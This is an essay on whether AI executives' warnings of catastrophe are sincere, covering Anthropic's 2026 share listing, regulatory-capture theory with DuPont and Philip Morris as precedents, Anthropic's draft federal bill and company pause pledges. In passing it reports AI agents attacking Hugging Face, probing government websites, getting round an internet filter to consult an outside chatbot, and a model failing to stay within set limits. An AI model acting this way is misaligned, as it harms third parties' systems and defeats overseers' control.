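If warnings of danger help sell a product, investors should have liked Anthropic, whose S-1 had 93 pages on risk. On 18 November 2026 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*, an Associated Press report. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives the proceeds as $81.3 billion and reports that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately, which made the whole deal the largest listing on record.

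So the warnings didn't frighten investors away, but that doesn't show that they attracted any. We can't know how much Anthropic would have raised if its leaders had kept quiet, and investors had other reasons to buy its shares. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Investors would probably have wanted shares in any software company whose sales had grown thirteenfold in a year.

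Suppose, using invented figures, that the sale had a 90% chance of succeeding if the warnings helped and an 80% chance if they hurt. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after the sale succeeds, put the chance that the warnings helped at 53%. The sale was likely to succeed either way, so its success is almost no evidence that they helped.

SpaceX is a rough comparison. It raised $85.7 billion in June, apparently without any comparable passage on extinction in its prospectus, and The Irish Times reports that it ended its first day with a higher valuation than Anthropic did. Investors were therefore willing to put that much money into a company with an AI business and a less alarming prospectus. But SpaceX also makes rockets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings.

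The research firm PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's value at $79 a share, according to The National. The sale price was only 5% higher, which leaves little room for a fear premium unless PitchBook's estimate already included one.

The shares then moved too much for their price on any one day to prove anything:

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 at the close | The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, fell about 2% |
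| 25 November | $73.85 at the lowest | Technology shares had been falling |
| 30 November | Up 15.5% on the day | Rumours about encryption; a large share index was about to add Anthropic |
| 3 December | $121.04 at the close | Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 |

The low comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the last price from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 stayed the same throughout, but an observer could have concluded on 25 November that they repelled investors and eight days later that they attracted them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that Facebook's shares fell below their offer price on their second day of trading in 2012, and that such a fall does not necessarily predict a company's long-term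 performance.

The leaders benefited personally from a high offer price. The Straits Times reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the banks that managed the sale, for over $280 million, or about $83 a share. Anthropic had first planned to charge no more than $78, so the extra $5 was worth about $17 million to each of them. This shows that they had an interest in making the company look valuable, but not that they thought frightening people would do it.

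### The encryption rumour

The clearest case of Anthropic's share price rising alongside a frightening story came eleven days after its listing. Over the weekend before Monday 30 November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory, probably Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. The shares rose 15.5% that Monday, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*.

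Anthropic's researchers had in fact found only theoretical weaknesses in a newer kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and exploiting them would take machines so advanced that they may never exist. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, thought that alarmed investors had apparently believed Anthropic might have a model able to cripple the web. If so, they reasoned as the publicity argument predicts.

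There are other explanations. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11% on the Friday, as investors prepared for Anthropic to join an MSCI index. Many funds copy MSCI's indices, and those copying this one would have to buy the shares. Tangermann also acknowledged in an earlier article, *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, that numerous factors were at work.

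The price after the results came out is better evidence. If investors had paid extra for a model that could break the internet, the price should have dropped when they learned that it couldn't, but it held up on the Tuesday and reached a record on the Thursday. Investors may have admired the research anyway, or other news may have offset a fall. In any case, this was a rumour about what a model could do, and Anthropic's leaders had issued no warning.

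### What an event study would need

Financial economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and subtract that from its movement on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly it responds to the market. If a share with a β of 1.5 and no drift rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 1.5%.

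Nobody appears to have published an event study of AI executives' warnings of catastrophe, and one would be hard to do yet. Anthropic published its S-1 before its shares traded, so there was no share price to react. The shares have also been extremely volatile. If their abnormal returns typically vary by 7% a day, a researcher would need about 190 separate warnings to detect an average effect of 1%. Each warning would also have to contain something new and come on a day without other important news about the company. A study could use the shares of Google or Amazon, which own stakes in Anthropic, but the effect on companies that large would be tiny.

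### Whom do the warnings repel?

Warnings reach the public as well as investors. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Meredith Whittaker's view that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, at least among the public. The experiments didn't measure whether the added worry made people buy less.

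Public opinion of AI was poor by the time Anthropic listed its shares. Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology. WPXI's report describes public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods, and The Irish Times mentions protesters outside the Nasdaq building on the first day of trading. Executives' warnings alone don't explain this, because people also dislike data centres near their homes and fear for their jobs.

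AI companies' advertising suggests that they don't expect fear to win over ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and helped people imagine themselves as entrepreneurs. Other commercials showed AI organising book clubs or writing a child's fan letter. None of these themes involves danger. A defender of the publicity argument could answer that companies reassure customers in commercials and impress investors in interviews, but each audience also sees the messages meant for the other.

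At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei mentioned "very real risks", according to Moran, but WPXI reported that he tried to dampen fears by stressing that humans would stay in control, and he talked about curing diseases. If he believed that fear attracted investors, this was an odd time to calm them. But Anthropic had sold its shares the night before, so he had less reason to frighten them by then.

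## Can a warning bring a company favourable regulation?

Legislators also hear producers' warnings, and they may respond with a law that a company's rivals find harder to obey than it does. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Critics suspected AI executives of seeking this within hours of the 2023 statement on extinction. Like publicity, a favourable law is a hidden benefit of warning, and if it is valuable enough, even an executive who sees no danger will warn of one.

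### How a costly rule can pay

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a large firm might want regulation that costs it money. If a rule raises the costs of smaller competitors, they produce less, and the large firm can immediately charge more or sell more. It doesn't have to drive them out of business, or sell at a loss for a while as it would if it undercut them. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

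Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a rule raises the small firms' cost of making one more unit by ΔMC. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to it. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than ΔP. With a market share of 60%, an ε of 0.5 and an εₛ of 1, a rule that costs the small firms $9 a unit raises the price by $4. The dominant firm then profits from any rule that costs it less than $4 a unit.

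Safety rules for AI would mostly impose fixed costs, since an audit or a published safety plan costs about the same however many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so it helps a large firm only if small firms close or new ones never start.

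In an invented industry, one firm has annual sales of $10 billion, another has $600 million, and ten have $50 million each. Every firm makes a profit of 10% of its sales before a new safety law adds $10 million a year to each firm's costs.

| Firm | Profit before the law | Profit after the law | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $1,000 million | $990 million | 1% |
| Medium | $60 million | $50 million | 17% |
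| Each small firm | $5 million | −$5 million | 200% |

The small firms close. If half of their customers move to the large firm, it gains $250 million in sales and $25 million in profit, so the law leaves it $15 million better off. But if legislators exempt firms with sales below $500 million, the small firms stay open and the large firm loses $10 million. The medium firm, which might have grown into a serious rival, still loses 17% of its profit.

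### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can't easily argue for a law by saying it will hurt competitors, so it helps if somebody else wants the same law for a better reason. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) wrote that when he joined a US government body in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he found that businesses did not always oppose the costly ones. Some were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

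Yandle's example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought industries want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses, and that they do best when the law also addresses a real public concern.

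The theory does not imply that the Baptists were wrong about drink. In the AI debate, researchers who fear human extinction play the Baptists' role, and critics say the companies play the bootleggers'. These roles overlap more than in Yandle's example, because the companies' chief executives both sell AI and warn about it.

The two groups would disagree about other laws, since a Baptist would also want the police to raid the bootleggers' stills. So the useful questions about any rule a producer supports are whom it binds, what it costs the producer, and whether it displaces a stricter law.

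### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed this and warned of the economic cost of hasty rules, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. *Du Pont*, a hostile history from Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

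In September 1986 DuPont stopped opposing limits on CFCs and began supporting them. It backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000, and in March 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont said it had followed the science. British scientists had reported in 1985 that there was a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a review, which concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to stop producing CFCs. A manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

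*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a commercial explanation for DuPont's support for regulating CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few big chemical companies had the skill and money to make them. But DuPont had abandoned its research on substitutes in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay for them while CFCs were legal, and regulation would create that market. DuPont also wanted the rules to be international, because US producers had lost about 20% of the world market through an American ban on CFCs in aerosols, while European companies went on selling.

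The change of policy in 1986 fits both explanations, since the ozone hole changed both the science and the politics. The events of early 1988 are more useful. According to Smith (1998), senators wrote to DuPont that February asking it to stop production, and the company replied that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. It reversed itself the next month. DuPont's commercial interest in substitutes was the same in both months, so the panel's report must have made the difference, by convincing the company either of the danger or that governments were about to act. Maxwell and Briscoe stress the second possibility.

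DuPont's later behaviour followed its commercial timetable more closely. The Cry Wolf Project records that in January 1990, before DuPont's substitutes were ready, the company testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". By 1991 its executives were urging the US government to speed up the phase-out. A defender could rightly say that a phase-out is harder without substitutes, but Smith observes that DuPont's view of whether substitutes existed changed with its policy.

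DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a new chemical, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. DuPont also had little revenue to lose by conceding the danger, since CFCs were only about 2% of its sales.

DuPont's eventual warning was correct, whatever its motives: CFCs do destroy ozone. But DuPont resisted regulation of a business it wanted to keep until regulation promised it a better one, and a listener who relied on DuPont alone would have learned of the danger twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper. In fairness to DuPont, the National Academy of Sciences had also lowered its estimate of the damage in the early 1980s.

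### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

The cigarette maker Philip Morris campaigned for a law that would regulate its own product. In 1999 it was still fighting the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in court over whether the agency had any authority over tobacco. Privately, it was preparing for regulation. *Tobacco Company Efforts* describes an internal presentation from that year on questions where it would be "desirable to work with regulators". By 2004 the company was supporting a bill to give the FDA the authority it had opposed.

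McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied why the company sought regulation, using internal documents that became public under the industry's settlement with the states. The company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. It hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and improve its position in lawsuits.

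Philip Morris's plan included admitting that smoking was dangerous, because it wanted people to see smoking as an informed adult's choice to use a risky product, and the company as a reasonable seller of one. Its leaders had come to see advantages even in admitting that cigarettes are addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, although an industry memo had once called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The company's market research also found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, 2005). The company could therefore cite the danger of cigarettes when asking for regulation, and expect that regulation to make them seem safer.

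When Congress passed such a law in 2009, rival cigarette companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's leading brand. Limits on advertising and new products most help the brand that people already smoke, which is the mechanism Salop and Scheffman described. The law also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes. But it gave the agency real powers, and many health groups had wanted it for years. McDaniel and Malone called strong regulation a critical goal and advised caution rather than opposition.

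The documents record what Philip Morris expected to gain, which is the evidence the Tenth Circuit would want. Outsiders know much less about the private expectations of AI companies, so they have to judge mainly from the rules the companies support.

### Altman in Washington and Europe

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement on extinction, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He added that the burden should fall on the leading companies, not on small startups or open-source projects.

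The following week he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which EU legislators were then drafting. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* connects the threat to a requirement that companies publish summaries of the copyrighted data they train on. He withdrew the threat within days. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as high-risk by default.

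Altman therefore asked for a rule nobody had drafted while objecting to rules that legislators had already drafted. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that companies in this position would naturally want to "reframe the discussion". But the European rules Altman opposed had little to do with extinction, and someone who feared an uncontrollable AI might sincerely think that copyright summaries would do nothing to prevent one. The better criticism is that Altman gave up nothing by proposing licensing. His proposal had no threshold, fee or test, so nobody could tell what it would cost OpenAI or whom it would keep out of the market.

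### California's two bills

In 2024, California's legislators drafted an AI bill, Senate Bill 1047, in enough detail that companies had to support or oppose it. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded small companies almost by definition. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over a disaster.

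OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill, which they should have liked if the leading companies had been issuing warnings to get a law that only they could afford. OpenAI said that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and legislators made many of them. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

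The milder SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual sales above $500 million, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not.

Anthropic's support for the bill was weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looked. The company said the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, so complying would add little burden. The law could still burden rivals that did less. But a company that believed in the danger would also have adopted those practices before the law required them, and would want its rivals to do the same.

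### The Sacks dispute

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about Clark's fear of what AI systems were becoming.

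Dario Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with sales below $500 million and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

Amodei's argument about SB 53 was stronger than Sacks's. In the invented industry above, exempting the small firms turned the large firm's gain into a loss, and SB 53's exemption works the same way. Sacks could answer that a successful startup would still cross the threshold and that narrow laws tend to expand. Both predictions may be right, but Anthropic would have been paying for compliance in the meantime. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's responsibility for the number of state bills. That March, OpenAI had counted 781 state AI bills in a submission asking the federal government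 for relief from them.

The dispute did not settle what Anthropic would ask for in Washington. A single national standard can be stricter than the state laws it replaces or a way to escape them.

### What would a believer ask for?

A company that believes its own warnings would also ask for regulation. Meredith Whittaker wanted the signatories to unplug their data centres, but an executive who did so alone would lose the market to less careful rivals and might make nobody safer. A law that slows every company down avoids this problem. So a request for regulation is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the company is acting from belief or greed.

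The details are more informative. The figures in the illustration below are invented, and the third column describes a company that sees no danger but wants an advantage.

| What the company supports | Chance if it believes the danger | Chance if it only wants an advantage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation in general | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| A rule that costs it heavily and leaves stricter laws in place | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
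| A rule that costs it little and replaces stricter laws | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last row is evidence against a company believing its own warning, but it isn't conclusive, because a frightened company might accept a weak law if it thought Congress would pass nothing better.

OpenAI moved towards the first row in 2026. In its 2025 submission it had wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government, but on 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so, like DuPont in 1986, it had reason to expect regulation whatever it said. Whether states could add their own rules also matters more than whether the national rules are mandatory. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political fund in 2025 that supported one national framework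 instead of state laws.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the company confirmed that the draft was its own. The draft was based on a framework that Anthropic had published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

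That scope exempts small companies, but the spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales yet. The scope does little to raise the costs of Anthropic's main rivals. Google and Meta have far larger sales, so a fixed compliance cost would take up a larger share of Anthropic's sales than of theirs.

Companies would have to test their models, publish reports, protect whistleblowers, maintain a security programme and undergo outside evaluation. The evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

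Enforcement was the weak part. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones objected in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the threshold. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could act.

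Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that evaluators could certify themselves, which might lead them to compete by offering the least troublesome audits. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the companies could pay the evaluators directly, so long as the pay didn't depend on the findings. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the judge would have no duty to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

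The draft would also have displaced state laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, and similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden many of the same state laws, but it gave federal officials more power to set standards and shut models down.

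Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the proposal contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports the same position, that Congress should override the states only with a "rigorous" law. The proposal contradicts this position only if the draft was not a strong law. Since federal officials couldn't have updated its standards without a new Act of Congress, the critics had good grounds for calling it weak.

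Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI was more generous. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said that Anthropic had done more than other leading AI companies by proposing it, though the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's suggestion that even someone who took safety seriously might limit shutdown powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason for distrust, since the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Mowshowitz himself concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

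These explanations are compatible, since a company can believe that AI may be catastrophic and still write a bill that mainly protects it from a hostile president. But a legislator who compared Amodei's warnings with the draft would have found that the warnings described a much larger danger than the proposed remedy addressed. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so legislators were likely to hear a lot about both the warnings and the bill.

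### A floor instead of a ceiling

Anthropic soon retreated after a backlash that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft translated existing ideas for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He also said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

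On 30 November Amodei published a stricter outline as part of his call to slow AI development. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a company from training or releasing one if safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable to people they injured, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The outline is much closer to the middle row of the table above than the October draft was. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says it was more detailed and more restrictive than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed, although it fell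 short of the ban some legislators wanted.

Mowshowitz had accused Anthropic of trying to get state laws overridden while Republicans still controlled Congress. On 3 November Democrats won both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected states to move faster than Congress. A sceptic could say that Amodei gave up the override once it had become hard to get, much as DuPont gave up CFCs once it expected governments to restrict them. But two weeks before the election, Cimino had already promised to revise the wording. Even so, Anthropic will show what it is prepared to accept only when a bill with the outline's terms comes to a vote and the company's lobbyists have to decide whether to support it.

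One part of the outline does fit Salop and Scheffman's theory closely. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to cut off remote access from China to data centres. These measures would raise the costs of Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while chip sellers and data-centre owners, not Anthropic, would lose the sales. He argues that a longer American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. Someone who feared a careless race would support these measures, but so would someone who wanted to raise competitors' costs, so his support is weak evidence of whether he fears such a race.

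## What have AI companies and their leaders paid for their warnings?

A company loses nothing by supporting a law until legislators pass it. An executive's past sacrifices are better evidence of what he believes. For each warning and any act that accompanied it, a listener can ask what the speaker lost, whether outsiders could check the loss, whether he could reverse it, and what he got in return.

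### Altman and Musk before OpenAI

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Tesla, his car company, had just announced its Autopilot driver-assistance system, so such remarks were, if anything, slightly bad for its business. He had also owned shares in DeepMind until Google bought it in January 2014, and he said he had invested to keep an eye on the technology, not to make money.

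Elon Musk lost very little by warning about AI. But in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, for research on keeping AI safe. Anyone could verify the gift, and he couldn't take it back. It was less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes put at about $12 billion that year.

Sam Altman's February 2015 remark about superhuman machine intelligence was disinterested. He was then running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and few of the startups it funded depended on what people thought of AI.

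His position changed within months. On 25 May he e-mailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The e-mail later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In December the two men and several colleagues launched OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion from donors. Fear of AI had become useful to them, because it gave OpenAI its purpose and helped it recruit researchers who could have earned more elsewhere.

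Nothing public shows that Altman was already planning a laboratory in February, so the remark still looks sincere. But his later decision to build AI is poor evidence that he had stopped fearing it, since in the e-mail he gave that fear as a reason for building it.

Musk had more to gain from his best-known later warning. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause and also incorporated xAI. The pause would have held back OpenAI but not xAI, which had no work to pause.

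### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. Anthropic gave up nothing that day by making the promise, but in Fearon's terms the promise tied its hands.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone may make nobody safer, so someone who feared catastrophe could have made this change. But the same reasoning applied in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause. It may have hoped then that rivals or governments would adopt the same rule.

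Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later said Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class, then its most capable, in February. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge in about the month when it was most likely to need it. No public evidence shows that having the models led Anthropic to drop the pledge, and the company did keep Mythos off general sale until June. But it did so by choice, and outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise.

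Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's valuation more than doubled by May. Its critics did little beyond complaining. That makes the original promise look weaker in hindsight, because a company that means to break a promise will still make it if the reputation it gains is worth more than the penalty for breaking it. If the reputation is worth 3, an observer who put the penalty at 10 in 2023 had good reason to believe Anthropic, but one who now puts it at 1 has little reason to believe a similar promise from any AI company.

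### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work on its strongest models several times in August and September 2026. Pausing is a greater sacrifice than signing a warning, because the company loses research time and launches its products later. The table lists each pause and what happened just before it.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level of danger |
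| 18 August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| By 25 September | All other training, testing and tool-using work on its most capable models | On 20 September an agent got round an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot |
| 28 September (press report) | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set |

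OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra*. The Press Trust of India covered the September one in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

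So every stop followed an incident or a worrying test result. Legal pressure was also building. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September, and on 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading AI companies. A company that went on training the same agents after they had broken into somebody's computers would give a plaintiff good evidence of "conscious disregard" for safety. Stopping carries little legal risk because of the rule on later safety improvements. Companies therefore have a legal incentive to pause after an incident, whatever they believe.

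Legal advice alone probably doesn't account for the breadth of the September pause. OpenAI stopped almost everything its most capable models did with tools, though it could have stopped only the training run that had gone wrong. The simplest explanation is that it didn't trust its own controls. That is embarrassing for a seller of AI agents to concede, and buyers have reason to care.

But it is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders expect human extinction, because a company that thought extinction absurd would also stop agents that kept attacking other people's computers. Anthropic's August pause was similar. After disclosing its own models' intrusions, the company halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

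The August pauses were also short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Outsiders had to take its word for what had stopped. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not go on sale in October, but not whether OpenAI's staff kept using it. Staff use matters because Amodei and others now worry most about companies using their models to build better ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that withheld them would give up revenue without reducing the danger of using its models to build better ones.

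### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

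He had rejected earlier calls for a slowdown. He argued that the models of 2023 couldn't deceive people or act in the world to any serious extent, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause, but that they now had plenty. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress, and he proposed three steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised |
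|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get ongoing access like an employee's, check safety practices and report incidents | Each company | To do it at once, whatever rivals did |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | AI companies in democracies, with help from governments | Nothing by itself |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments | Nothing by itself |

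Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it, but made slowing down conditional on other people. Amodei had a reason for this condition, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, and he wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

Still, he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic would give up little relative to its rivals by slowing down with them, and nothing if they refused, so the proposal alone required almost no sacrifice.

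Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to list its shares and had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead might well want a slowdown, but whether it would gain from one depends on what would happen otherwise. If AI systems are beginning to speed up their own development, the leader's advantage should grow, so the leader loses most from a slowdown. If they aren't, rivals will probably catch up, and a slowdown protects the leader. Karpf's suspicion is therefore more convincing to readers who doubt Amodei's account of the technology.

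The essay may have put some money at risk. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading, but the company was about to sell some, and a slump in the sector would have lowered their price. A call for slower progress is worse news for investors than a remark about extinction, because it is a plan to delay the products they are paying for.

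Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, didn't expect investors to mind. He said they would if the companies were "genuine" and gave up listing their shares, buying more computing power and training more models, but that the companies weren't saying they would do so. Altman did call a listing "ill-advised" for now, which put OpenAI's off until at least 2027. The delay may not have been much of a sacrifice, since AI companies can raise enormous sums privately, as Anthropic had in May, when it raised $65 billion.

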